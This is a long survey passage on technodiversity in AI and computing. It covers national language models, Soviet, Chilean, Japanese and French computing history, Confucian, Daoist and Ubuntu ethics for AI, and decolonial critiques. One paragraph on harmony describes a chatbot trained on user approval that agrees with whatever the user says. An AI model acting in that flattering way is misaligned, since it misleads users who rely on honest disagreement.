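Brookings (2026) is more cautious, because a few suppliers dominate every layer from minerals to applications. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others and spreads the risk over several suppliers and partners. Vietnam already does something like this, combining domestic platforms and its own cloud with help from both Nvidia and Huawei.

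Chen expects Southeast Asian countries to choose American models and chips, Chinese ones, or a mixture. Because the American and Chinese products do much the same job, a government can use a Chinese offer to get better terms from an American company. For this kind of bargaining, a similar product from a second supplier is nearly as useful as a different technology. The competition would do little for a community that wanted neither product.

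The other reason is public service, because companies have little incentive to support languages whose speakers are few or poor. Many open models had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao for SEA-LION's purposes, so its developers added more. In Switzerland, Apertus has become clearly better at translating into Romansh, the country's smallest national language, as persoenlich.com reported in *Lia Rumantscha* in October 2026. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers says its own translation system contributed to the improvement.

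An office can also use a public model for work it would rather not send abroad. According to CSCS (2026), the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Neither job needs the best model, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus isn't meant to compete with the best commercial models.

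A weak model can still be a waste of public money. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has passed four million downloads but still struggles with key tasks. Some users called it "unusable" soon after its launch, and the download count doesn't show how many people kept using it. Lu and colleagues note that New York City spent more than $600,000 building a legal chatbot, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. They suggest that a government without enough data or skill may do better to buy a reliable model and connect it to local documents.

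Public ownership also gives the state more influence over the advice people receive. Lu and colleagues note that governments may see a culturally aligned model as a way to keep traditions alive among young people who are adopting global norms. In the eldest child's case, the state may have to pay for less care if the child stays to look after the parents. A ministry could therefore save money with a model that recommends staying, while presenting it as a defence of tradition. Publishing the training data and principles, as the Apertus team does, would make such a bias easier to find, but someone would still have to look for it.

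## National computing traditions that diverged and converged

Governments and universities built their own computers long before language models existed, and some of those machines differed from American computers more than any national chatbot today differs from American chatbots. Nearly all of these computers have disappeared. Technodiversity in computing may be impossible if they lost on merit, or only fragile if they disappeared because of bureaucratic and military decisions.

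### A computer that counted in threes

Setun, the Soviet base-three computer, was built partly because of a quarrel. Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician at Moscow State University, expected another institute to give him a finished computer. According to Nitusov's *Nikolay Petrovich Brusentsov*, the computer's designer refused because Sobolev had voted for a rival candidate in an Academy of Sciences election. In 1956 Sobolev therefore had a young engineer, Nikolay Brousentsov (also spelled Brusentsov), start work on a small, cheap machine for schools, laboratories and design offices.

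Most computers use the digits 0 and 1, but Setun used −1, 0 and 1. If − stands for −1 and + for 1, and the columns from the right are worth 1, 3, 9 and so on, the number 5 is + − −, because 9 − 3 − 1 = 5. Swapping the signs gives − + +, or −5, so the machine didn't need a separate way to mark negative numbers. Rounding was simple too, because replacing the last digit with 0 gives the nearest multiple of three. For example, 5 becomes + − 0, or 6. In decimal, replacing the last digit of 19 with 0 gives 10, although 20 is nearer.

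The Setun's designers chose base three for engineering reasons that had little to do with Russian philosophy. Brousentsov, Maslov and colleagues explain in *Development of ternary computers at Moscow State University* that they could not get transistors and that vacuum tubes were unreliable. They built their circuits from magnetic cores and diodes, and found that these worked well with three values. The first Setun was ready in December 1958 and passed its official tests in April 1960.

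The factory made only 10 to 15 Setuns a year. Production stopped in 1965 after about 50 machines, despite unfilled orders. A binary computer replaced Setun, though it was no faster and cost more than 2.5 times as much. Nitusov writes that the factory had no interest in large runs because Setun was too cheap, which would make sense if planners judged the factory by the value of its output.

This account comes mainly from the people who built the machine. Weatherby (2017) is more critical in *Hegel 2.0*. Brousentsov had no switch with three settings, so he used two gates for each digit and left one value of the second gate unused. Two ordinary gates can store two bits, but a base-three digit carries only log₂ 3, or about 1.58, so roughly a fifth of the capacity was wasted. Setun therefore doesn't prove that base three is better, though officials didn't base their decision to drop the machine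 on evidence that base three was worse.

### Copying the System/360

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers, from small to large, that could all run the same programs. Soviet factories were then making many computers that could not run each other's programs, and the 1966 economic plan called for a compatible Soviet family.

According to V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, a commission decided in January 1967 that the new machines should copy a foreign design exactly so that they could run its existing software (*An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, Russian Virtual Computer Museum). He says nobody in the country was seriously trying to write comparable operating systems or databases. Officials also considered British, German and French partners, but IBM's documentation was the most complete, and Soviet bookshops already sold some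 of its manuals in translation.

Levin dates the final choice of IBM to the end of 1969. Some people may have settled on it much earlier, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, recalls a senior Academy official leaking such a decision about ten years before the article appeared. That would be shortly before Setun's production stopped, but Brousentsov and colleagues blame the stoppage on officials' hostility to an unplanned university project and do not mention IBM. The Soviet Union and its allies later made more than 15,000 of the IBM-compatible machines, but a Moscow factory kept building the Soviet-designed BESM-6, a fast scientific computer, into the late 1980s.

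Levin, defending his own decision, concluded that "there was nothing specific in our country" that required a different kind of computer for Soviet users. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to give a less flattering explanation, in which government departments pursued their own interests and the authorities ignored alternatives proposed by leading scientists. But companies elsewhere made a similar choice. According to Kuzminskiy, Soviet organisations failed to license IBM's operating system in 1967, while Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan later succeeded.

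### Networks for a planned economy

On 1 October 1970 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov asked the Politburo to pay for OGAS, a national computer network for running the Soviet economy. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes his aim as "electronic socialism". Officials would still set production by plan rather than by market prices, but computer models would help them plan faster and anticipate imbalances.

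The proposed Soviet network would have had a command centre in Moscow, but authorised users anywhere could have contacted each other directly. In Gershon's interview *Questions for Ben Peters*, the historian Benjamin Peters says that its designers pictured a nervous system for a nation of workers, with the state as the brain. The designers of ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, pictured a single brain made up of its users. Peters warns against making too much of these metaphors, because what people did when they tried to build the networks mattered more.

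OGAS did not receive its funding, and the following year a Communist Party congress endorsed only the expansion of local information systems. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters blames competition between self-interested ministries and officials, and attributes ARPANET's success to state subsidies and collaborative research. If that is right, the Soviet project failed partly because the planned economy was much less coordinated than its name implied. The network was never built, so it is unknown whether it would have improved planning.

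Chile got further with Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government began in 1971 with the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer. Nationalised factories sent figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where a program checked them for problems such as raw material shortages or rising absenteeism. It warned the workers concerned, and alerted the government if a figure went far outside its normal range. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the historian Eden Medina shows that Beer wanted factories to keep as much freedom as possible, although workers had little part in designing the models.

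Cybersyn used ordinary equipment and first ran on an IBM System/360, the family of computers that the Soviet Union was copying. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to keep supplies moving, but the full system never came into regular use. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, and competition from another computer system played no part. The project had lasted only two years, during an economic crisis, which was too short a time to show whether Cybersyn could have managed an economy.

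### Logic machines and free terminals

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to change how computers reason. The project used logic programming, in which people state facts and rules and the machine searches for what follows, whereas in ordinary programming they tell it which steps to take. For example, given that Hana is Jun's mother, Jun is Mina's father, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out that Hana is Mina's grandmother. The project's engineers wanted machines with many processors that could try many rules at once.

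Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project used logic programming languages designed for many processors working in parallel. To keep the processors from interfering with one another, the languages made a program commit to one applicable rule and abandon the others, so it could miss an answer that a full search would find. The engineers built working machines, but general-purpose workstations overtook them in speed, helped by a much larger market, and the project failed commercially. It was also less distinctively Japanese than its reputation suggests. Logic programming came largely from researchers in France and Britain, and the British government responded to the project with a similar programme.

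France's Minitel was a commercial success for decades. The chat services that Feenberg describes ran on both public and private equipment. The state telephone company gave subscribers a simple terminal and carried their messages, while private firms ran most of the services on their own computers. The telephone company charged users by the minute and passed part of the money on to the firms. Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll argue in *Minitel: Welcome to the Internet* (2017) that this arrangement encouraged private innovation, contrary to the usual account that the state stifled it.

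In 1987 the French network that carried Minitel was the largest public network of its kind in the world. West Germany opened a similar service in 1983, but it was much less popular. German users had to buy or rent special equipment, while the French got terminals free. That probably explains more of the difference than anything in the French view of the world. Minitel still had 10 million connections a month in 2009, but the web offered far more services and connected people across borders. Minitel closed in 2012.

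### Chinese text on an ordinary keyboard

Chinese character input methods are still in use. A keyboard can't have a key for every character, so people type information about the character, such as its parts or its sound, and a program finds it. In the Cangjie method, which Chu Bong-Foo invented in 1976, a user writes 明 ("bright") by pressing the A and B keys, which stand for its two parts, 日 (sun) and 月 (moon). With a pinyin method, the user types the sound, "ming", and picks the character from a list.

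In *The Chinese Computer* (2024), Thomas Mullaney treats Chinese computer input as a different way of writing rather than a makeshift version of Western typing. The keystrokes are instructions for retrieving the text, not the text itself. People type this way on the same computers, and often the same keyboards, that are used elsewhere.

Different methods of typing Chinese have survived partly because people don't have to agree on one. A Cangjie user and a pinyin user can send each other the same character without knowing how the other typed it. There has still been some convergence on pinyin, because it needs almost no training for people who can already spell out Mandarin sounds in the Latin alphabet, whereas methods based on a character's shape take longer to learn.

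### What made the systems converge

Different causes ended different projects, and some of them would have operated in almost any culture.

| Cause | Example | Would it operate in any culture? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Workstations overtook the Fifth Generation machines | Yes, if people want the same tasks done faster |
| Economies of scale | Mass-market processors had far more buyers to pay for improvements | Yes, wherever designing a chip costs much more than making another copy |
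| Software compatibility | The Soviet Union copied the System/360 | Yes, if people want the same programs |
| Network effects | The web replaced Minitel | Yes, if people want to reach the same services and users |
| Political decision | Officials stopped Setun and refused to fund OGAS | No, another government could have decided otherwise |
| Coup | Soldiers overthrew Chile's government | No |
| Embargo | American restrictions kept IBM from selling freely to Moscow | No |

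Economies of scale depend least on culture. A mass-produced chip costs a fraction of one made for a single community, whatever that community thinks computers are for. Software compatibility depends more on what people want. IBM's programs were useful in the Soviet Union because ministries and factories there had much the same accounts to keep and stocks to manage as American companies. A community that wanted none of those programs would have had less reason to copy IBM's machine.

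Embargoes can make national computing traditions converge or diverge. In the 1960s, an embargo helped lead to the copying of foreign technology that might otherwise have been bought, while recent restrictions on China have encouraged Chinese companies to design their own chips.

### One best design, or an early lead

Countries with different languages, economies and official philosophies all ended up with binary, general-purpose computers on one internet. The simplest explanation is that engineers eventually find the best design. Sloan (2025), in *The trinary dream endures*, says that binary's match with the "on" and "off" states of electric current was "just too effective, or seductive". He adds that current isn't naturally on or off, and that engineers have worked hard to make circuits behave as if it were.

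Levin was persuaded by the fact that large companies in several countries had adopted the same idea of a compatible family of computers. But many of them were following IBM, so their agreement was partly evidence of IBM's influence. The argument would be stronger if the countries had reached the same design independently.

The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur offer a different explanation, path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental events limit later choices. Suppose machine A is worth 10 points to a buyer and machine B is worth 12, and each gains 0.1 points for every existing user, because more users means more programs. If A already has 100 users and B has none, A is worth 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 points and B is worth 12. The next buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to later buyers. B would need more than 80 users before anyone had a reason to switch, even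 though everyone would be better off if they all used B.

The numbers are invented, and the model shows only that a worse design *can* win. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the evidence that a better keyboard lost to QWERTY, David's best-known example. Showing that Setun corresponds to B in the model would require evidence that base three would have been better with equal investment, not just that Setun's builders were satisfied with the machine.

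The case for one best design looks strongest where physics constrains the choice most directly. In most electronic components, two states are easier to tell apart than three, regardless of anyone's beliefs about the cosmos. The case is weaker for IBM's instruction set, and weaker still for the choice between a public network with a billing system and a web where advertising funds much of the content.

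### Whether any of them was a second cosmotechnics

Brousentsov and his colleagues chose base three for practical reasons, and users did engineering calculations on their machine much as they would have on a binary one. Brousentsov did come to believe that three-valued logic, which he traced to Aristotle, suits nature and human thought better than two-valued logic, and this is the closest any of these engineers came to building a cosmology into hardware. Weatherby concludes that "there has never been a Hegelian computer" after considering whether base three could have given dialectical philosophy its own machine.

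The Soviet Union is a harder case for Hui than Setun is, because it had an official philosophy of nature, history and human beings, with consequences for machines. In a letter that Weatherby quotes, the American cyberneticist Warren McCulloch complained that Soviet thinkers denied that any machine could think. They held that thinking was dialectical and belonged to human beings, who had language and had developed in society. Yet the state that promoted this philosophy copied IBM's computers, including their instruction sets. Hui could reply that Soviet Marxism was never a real alternative because it shared the modern aim of raising production. That seems fair, but it implies that even a revolution and a different economic system may not be enough to produce a real alternative.

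Cybersyn comes closer because of Beer's theory, in which a worker, a factory, an industry and a nation are all systems of the same form, each inside the next. The theory gave Chile's engineers their own way of describing what they managed, an idea of success that combined stability with freedom for each part, and a larger order to which every part belonged. But that order covered only the economy, and Cybersyn, though a political alternative to American computing, was still a version of the same modern project. Beer had developed his theory largely through British industry and management consulting, and Hui sees cybernetics as a source of the problem because it reduces the world to what a system can use.

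Chinese input methods preserve a writing system that is older than any of these projects and that people use every day. They don't give computing a new purpose, since people use them to type everything from tax returns to poems.

None of these teams set out to build what Hui has in mind, so their failures are weak evidence that nobody could. A community that did try would probably find it easier to follow the example of Chinese input methods, which changed how people use a shared machine without cutting them off from everyone else's programs. It would then have to avoid adopting the purposes built into those programs.

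## Confucian and other non-Western proposals for AI ethics

A community that wants to use a shared technology for its own purposes first has to decide what those purposes are. Philosophers who draw on Confucianism have given some of the most detailed answers. For about fifteen years a few of them, later joined by roboticists, have asked how those answers would change actual technology. Most of their proposals change the values a familiar technology follows, but a few come close to changing what it is for.

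### Persons made of roles

Rosemont and Ames (2016), in *Confucian Role Ethics*, start from relationships, whereas modern Western ethics usually starts from individuals who then form them. On their reading of the early Confucian texts, a person consists of the roles he or she lives, such as daughter, teacher or neighbour, and has no self apart from them. *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics* (2010) describes Confucius himself through his roles, including strict teacher, incorruptible official and concerned neighbour.

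Duties come with the roles. "Teacher" is a thick word, like "gratitude", because it both describes a person's relationship to a student and sets a standard for being a good teacher. People learn the standard mostly from good examples around them, and much less from abstract principles.

Roles also come in pairs, so asking what a good eldest child would do means asking what good parents would do too. Good parents might well want their child to take the job abroad, so role ethics doesn't automatically side with the extended family. The Korean *hyo* comes from the Chinese *xiao*, which Rosemont and Ames translate as "family reverence" instead of "filial piety".

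A rights-based theory would ask whether anyone may stop the eldest child from leaving, and an outcome-based theory would ask which choice has the best effects overall. AI researchers know these two approaches much better. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a claim that utilitarian values pervade AI governance. The survey found that work based on duties was mostly theoretical and that attempts to build systems on virtue ethics, which asks what makes a person's character and life good, were at an early stage.

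Rosemont and Ames argue that individualism can't support social justice, because a libertarian can always answer one appeal to individual freedom with another. This argument is hasty, because Rawls, whom they include in the criticism, based a case for redistribution on what free individuals would agree to.

They also point out that classical Chinese had no words for "rights", "autonomy", "choice", "dilemma" or even "ought". A language can express an idea without a single word for it, so this doesn't prove the early Confucians lacked these ideas. But it does raise a doubt about testing models with dilemmas, as Jeripity Venkata did. Such a test records which option a model recommends, but little about how the family should live with either one.

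### Harmony as a balance of differences

In an old Chinese story, the duke of Qi boasts that he and his minister Ju are in harmony, because Ju agrees with everything he says. The philosopher Yanzi replies that this is only sameness, like trying to make soup by adding water to water.

In *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination*, Li (2020) explains what Confucians mean by harmony. In active harmony, differences between the parties create tension. The parties make allowances for one another, change in the process, and have to keep renewing the arrangement. Each must also get its due, which depends on the circumstances and need not be an equal share. This requirement separates harmony from domination, in which one side controls the other and may still keep the peace.

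Passive harmony is peaceful coexistence without engagement. Li's example is from the Daoist classic attributed to Laozi, in which people in neighbouring countries can hear each other's roosters and dogs but never meet. Li considers passive harmony better than conflict but much less valuable than active harmony.

Minister Ju resembles a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says, and a company that trains on users' approval risks producing one. Steerable pluralism looks more like passive harmony, because each user gets the requested view and nobody has to deal with anyone else's. An Overton answer presents all the views but doesn't combine them. Active harmony would require people who disagree to answer one another, as they do at the mediation centre, so it depends more on who takes part in a conversation than on how many views a model can list.

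Li's concept of harmony leaves room for freedom, since a minister who can't disagree has nothing to contribute. But it doesn't make freedom an absolute right, and *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) recognises that harmony and freedom can always come into conflict. Harmony also differs from the greatest total welfare. A family that was happier overall because one member never spoke would not be in harmony.

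### From ethics to machines

Pak-Hang Wong made an early attempt to apply these ideas to technology. In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2011), he observed that philosophers of technology had paid little attention to non-Western traditions, and he set out to develop a Confucian alternative. A later chapter, *Dao, Harmony, and Personhood* (2021), emphasises social roles and everyday practices and rejects one-off judgements of a technology. On this approach, testing a product's safety before release would not be enough, because what matters is how people's conduct and relationships develop as they use it.

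In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong adds ritual (*li*), the shared forms of conduct through which people communicate and form their character. In *Epilogue*, Wang and Wong propose "harmonious technology" as the overall aim.

*Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) reports Wong's comment that a Confucian could have designed the "politeness feature" of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The paper describes the feature as making Alexa respond only to polite requests, and adds that its effect depends on Alexa's role. A father who ignores his daughter's rude request may teach her something that a stranger who ignored it would not. The feature needs little new code, but it gives a voice assistant the added purpose of improving its users' manners.

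The same paper discusses three principles that the philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed for robots. A robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. It should avoid causing people the greatest displeasure when it has other options. Under the third principle, it must help people improve morally, unless this conflicts with the first two, and must refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them. The duty to help people improve is the furthest from the aims of commercial assistants, which usually try to help users do what they already want.

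Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, go into more technical detail. They write a role-based norm as

R ∧ C ⇒ A

where R is a relationship, C is a set of conditions and A is the appropriate action. For example, if X is a police officer on duty and Y is a driver who is speeding, X may give Y a ticket. Each part can have a lower and an upper probability, because a robot may not be sure who somebody is. The robot can also infer roles. If X teaches a course and Y is enrolled in it, then X is Y's teacher and Y is X's student.

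Williams and colleagues think only one of the five relationships that early Confucians considered most important, friendship, clearly applies to robots. They replace the other four with the relationships between owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, and teammates.

This design would change how a robot works internally more than any system prompt could. But Williams and colleagues let designers use a utilitarian calculation to decide which actions are benevolent in each role. The ethics of a robot built that way might be little more than utilitarianism applied role by role.

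They also accept that a robot could talk about roles without reasoning about them. When someone asks it to fetch a wallet that isn't theirs, it could refuse by saying either that stealing is wrong or that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend wouldn't take it. If only the wording differs, this is the reskinning that the sceptic objects to. In a preliminary experiment on cheating, refusals that mentioned roles seemed to make a robot look more successful in its role, but appeals to general norms seemed better at making people mindful.

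Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, that a robot should object when someone proposes to violate a shared norm, even if this is impolite. Whether such rebukes would do any good depends partly on how shame affects people. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, notes that much English-language philosophy and psychology presumes shame to be largely destructive, while Confucian philosophy associates it with moral growth. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether a robot that made a user feel ashamed had worked.

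### Roles in language models

In Confucian ethics, duties come from a person's role, but researchers on language models usually use "role" in a different sense. *RoleCDE* (2026) tests models that play characters in moral dilemmas. Its "role" choice follows the character's personal core value and its "aligned" choice follows traditional values, which almost reverses the Confucian meaning.

Models already respond differently to users in different roles. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with twenty professional roles. The models tended to rate breaking the law as more wrong when the user was a debt collector or casino pit boss than when the user was a community organiser. These differences could simply be prejudices about occupations, and they don't show that the models understand what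 each role requires. The paper also raises the question of what a model should do when a user's roles conflict, as they can for someone who is both an employee and an eldest child. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) provides scenarios for testing this.

*PICACO* (2025), a method for giving a model several values through its prompt, represents Confucianism by four values from a standard psychological list: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. The method gives the model new values without changing the model itself. The four values are also a doubtful summary of Confucianism, because Yanzi criticized Ju precisely for conforming. Similarly, *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) uses Indonesia's state philosophy to test existing models.

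Two other proposals would change what developers optimise. *Positive Alignment* (2026) draws on several traditions, including Confucianism, and argues that a system may have to consider social harmony as well as its user's preferences. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes Relate, an approach that treats a relationship as the basic unit of ethics. Learning from human feedback instead uses a pair of replies as its unit, and Anthropic's constitutional method uses a written principle. Over months, users can become attached to a companion chatbot that remembers them and mirrors their moods, and a single comparison between two replies would not reveal that attachment.

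The criticism of paired replies is convincing, but the alternative would be hard to carry out. A developer might have to wait months to learn whether a chatbot had been good for a relationship, and would need to know a great deal about people's private lives.

### Hiding an illness from a parent

Suppose a woman in Shandong, China, learns that her father has lung cancer. She asks an AI assistant to rewrite the hospital's letter so that he will think he has a chest infection.

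This would not be an unusual wish. In *To Tell or Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) surveyed 180 physicians in Shandong and found that patients often do not learn they have cancer. According to *Chinese medical teachers' cultural attitudes influence palliative care education*, doctors in China usually tell the family first, and most families then ask them not to tell the patient.

An outcome-based assistant would compare the effects of telling the father the truth and hiding it. The same paper cites research in which Chinese patients wanted to know more often than their families or doctors wanted to tell them. Patients who did not clearly know their condition were more anxious and found it harder to talk with their families. This may be partly because families are more likely to hide the truth from anxious people. But *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* describes how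 hiding it also gets harder with time, since relatives have to invent a plausible reason for each new treatment. The assistant would probably advise telling the father, but it might help with the lie if he seemed unusually fragile.

A rights-based assistant would refuse to help deceive him, because the information concerns his own body. It might make an exception if he had already said he didn't want to know.

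A role-based assistant would base its advice on what a good daughter would do, but Confucians disagree about what that is. *Who defines good and bad?* describes families influenced by Confucianism that often make medical decisions together and absorb the patient's wishes into a collective will. Yet *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* notes that some Chinese scholars find support in Confucianism for telling patients the truth. Families disagree too. Most of the caregivers in *The sky on our shoulders*, an interview study on advanced lung cancer, had told the patient the truth, and one said their mother blamed them for it.

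Williams and colleagues' notation can express either view:

{child(X), parent(Y)} ∧ {ill(Y)} ⇒ conceal_from(X, Y)

{child(X), parent(Y)} ∧ {ill(Y)} ⇒ tell(X, Y)

Both norms have the correct form, so someone still has to choose between them. Li's account of harmony gives more guidance, although he does not discuss this case. The father can't contribute his view to the family's decision if he doesn't know what they are deciding. The household might be peaceful, but the father would have even less of a voice than Ju, who knew what he was agreeing to.

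An assistant designed on Li's principles would therefore probably refuse to falsify the letter, then ask the daughter what her father has said about wanting to know and who he would want to hear it from. It could help her prepare a first question for him, such as how much he would like the doctors to tell him. A good rights-based assistant might say much the same, so it would be hard to tell the two systems apart from their replies alone.

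A role-based developer would judge the result differently. The daughter, who asked for a forged letter, might rate the refusal poorly, but the developer would want to know how she and her father were getting on three months later. The father might also use the same assistant on his own phone and ask what his new pills are for. The assistant would then have a role toward him as well, and the five robot relationships don't settle what it would owe to each of them.

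### Daoist and Ubuntu proposals

Designers have borrowed mindfulness from Buddhism, but Daoism has influenced them less. For *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, A. P. Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) interviewed 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners about how people reflect on their lives. They contrast the results with self-tracking apps, which mostly treat reflection as reviewing data to improve oneself.

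They found three elements in Daoist reflection. Stillness means quieting the mind and loosening one's hold on fixed identities. Resonance, which they take from *ganying*, means attending to both one's inner state and the external situation. Emergence means letting understanding develop by adjusting to the body, other people and nature. One interviewee objected that someone who checks their daily screen time is already fixating on the number instead of the person.

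The most striking design idea is a tracker that regularly deletes what it has recorded, leaving people to interpret their experience for themselves. This would be easy to add to an existing app, but it would defeat the usual purpose of tracking, which is to build up a record and improve on it.

Aaron Zhu and colleagues cite cosmotechnics and describe technology as a kind of relation rather than a thing. As described, their proposal meets all three conditions suggested by Chinese medicine, because it has its own description of reflection, has its own idea of a good result, and places the user in a larger natural order. This makes it the best candidate here for a second cosmotechnics, although the study did not build or test the tracker. Some of its other suggestions also conflict with this approach, since an app that responded to people's emotions, their surroundings and the seasons would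 need to collect more data about them.

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets it as a duty to honour relationships in which people share a way of life and care about one another's good. Unlike Confucian role ethics, Metz's version doesn't start from family and political roles. In 2020 Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI and criticised designers for treating people as separate rational individuals.

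Ubuntu could change either an AI system's data or its purpose. Many South Africans belong to stokvels, savings clubs whose members pay in regularly. A bank that added stokvel payments to its credit scores would have better data but would still be ranking individuals. The purpose would change if a stokvel used a model to identify members in trouble so that the others could help them.

### Objections and replies

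Critics of Confucianism often point to its hierarchies, which traditionally placed rulers above ministers and husbands above wives. Li replies that although domination requires hierarchy, hierarchy can exist without it. A minister has a duty to object when the ruler goes wrong, and the ruler has a duty to treat the minister with respect. He adds that Confucians today should rely on democratic institutions instead of hoping for kind rulers. Williams and colleagues suggest that robots recognise "spouse and spouse" in place of "husband and wife", with new expectations for that relationship.

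These changes are sensible, but deciding which roles to revise requires a standard. *Role Ethics and Criticism* asks whether role ethics has one. If being a good husband only means being like other husbands, nobody could criticise a society in which most husbands were tyrants. Rosemont and Ames can reply that morality consists in the growth of relationships, and tyranny stunts them. This is a good reply, but it relies on growth for much of the moral guidance that they say roles provide.

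Official use has also damaged the word "harmony". In China, people say that someone "has been harmonized" when the state has interfered with them. Ule (2019), in *Harmony as an Ethical and Political Idea*, warns that political talk of harmony can hide social and economic conflicts. Li agrees that the word is abused, but replies that Yanzi was criticising this abuse more than two thousand years ago. Li's account gives people a way to check claims of harmony. If a ministry called its chatbot harmonious, they could ask whether the chatbot's answers ever contradicted the ministry. However, his definition is unlikely to stop a government that wants to suppress disagreement.

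The charge of selective reading is harder to answer. Rosemont and Ames openly modify the tradition for modern readers, and *PICACO* finds conformity in texts where Li finds the freedom to disagree. Anyone who carries on a tradition has to select from it. But when a company calls an assistant "Confucian", users need to know whose selection the company used, because two assistants with that label could give the daughter in Shandong opposite advice.

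Some philosophers doubt that role ethics is distinctively Confucian. *Role ethics as virtue ethics?* suggests that role ethics and virtue ethics may be two forms of the same broader kind of ethics. In a review of an earlier book by Ames, also called *Confucian Role Ethics*, Nuyen finds similar conceptions of the self in several Western traditions. Rosemont and Ames maintain that role ethics has no close Western counterpart, because it does not require an individual who exists before the roles and has the virtues.

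Whether Aristotle's followers could have designed the same assistant as Confucians hardly matters to a family that wants good advice, but it matters more for technodiversity. If they could have, the assistant's Confucian origin would not make it a different technology.

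## Decolonial AI and cosmotechnics

Even an assistant that its designers call Confucian needs people to label its training data, and companies often give this work to people in poorer countries. Decolonial writers start from facts like this. They agree with Hui that Europe spread its own way of thinking as if it were universal, but they more often ask who gained power from this and who still has it.

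### Colonialism, coloniality and data colonialism

Colonialism is foreign rule over a territory, its resources and its people's labour. It often ends, as British rule in Kenya did in 1963. Coloniality is the pattern of power that remains afterwards. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who introduced the term around 1990, saw this pattern in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Kenyan schools still teach most subjects in English, which helps explain why American AI companies can find annotators there. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o wanted to replace English as the language of teaching for the sake of Kenyans' own knowledge.

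Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now take data from people's lives, much as colonial powers took land and labour, and turn it into a commodity. They call this "data colonialism". The term applies to a phone user in London as well as one in Nairobi, so it can hide the difference between them. "Digital colonialism" makes that difference explicit. Yılmaz uses it in *Digital Colonialism, Ecological Crisis and the Limits of Techno-Primitivism* for the control that technology firms, mostly from rich countries, have over the platforms, software and data flows of poorer ones.

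### What decolonial AI criticises and proposes

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) apply the idea of coloniality to algorithms in *Decolonial AI*. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so part of the criticism came from inside the industry. The paper describes three kinds of harm: algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

Oppression can be unintentional. One widely used American program for choosing patients for extra medical support used past spending on them to estimate their need, and so rejected Black patients more often than white ones. Its developers could have fixed the immediate fault by changing the objective, but Mohamed and colleagues argue that people can't understand such failures without knowing the history behind them.

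Mohamed and colleagues' main example of exploitation is testing products on people with weaker legal protection. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. According to Mohamed and colleagues, it intended to use the tools later in American and British elections. That sequence fits Nigeria better than Kenya, whose election came after the American one of 2016, but the weaker protection matters regardless of the order.

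Dispossession happens when rules concentrate power or assets in a few hands. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows because they did not see their interests reflected in it. A country that depends on foreign suppliers is less free to refuse such agreements.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. Developers should question their own assumptions while they build a system, instead of waiting for a review at the end. People at the centres of power should learn from people outside them, which the paper calls "reverse tutelage". For example, users exposed the limits of a program that scored comments for toxicity, and its developers improved later versions. Finally, communities should be able to own AI systems, contest them and reverse their introduction.

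The last tactic requires the most of a company because it means giving up some control over decisions. A developer can question its assumptions and learn from users while still making every decision itself, as Anthropic did when it let the public help write a constitution. Mohamed and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory can oversimplify people's lives by dividing the world into centre and periphery, and that scholars can end up speaking for the oppressed.

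Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, ask related questions about language models, although they draw mainly on feminist theory. They think the word "bias" misleads people by suggesting that a model could have no position. They would rather ask what position a model's output reflects. The training text, fine-tuning, system prompt, application and conversation all shape that position. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful material but also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

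Murray-Rust and colleagues also observe that annotators are expected to declare their position, while the companies selling the models mostly describe themselves as neutral. Researchers publish annotators' demographics and ask them to reflect on how their backgrounds affect their labels. A company could therefore report the age and nationality of every annotator in Nairobi but nothing about the managers who wrote their instructions.

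### Where the two approaches differ

| Question | Decolonial AI | Cosmotechnics |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with present AI? | It continues colonial patterns of power | It spreads one idea of technology and progress |
| Who should change it? | The people it affects, with developers and governments | Each culture, by reworking its own technical thought |
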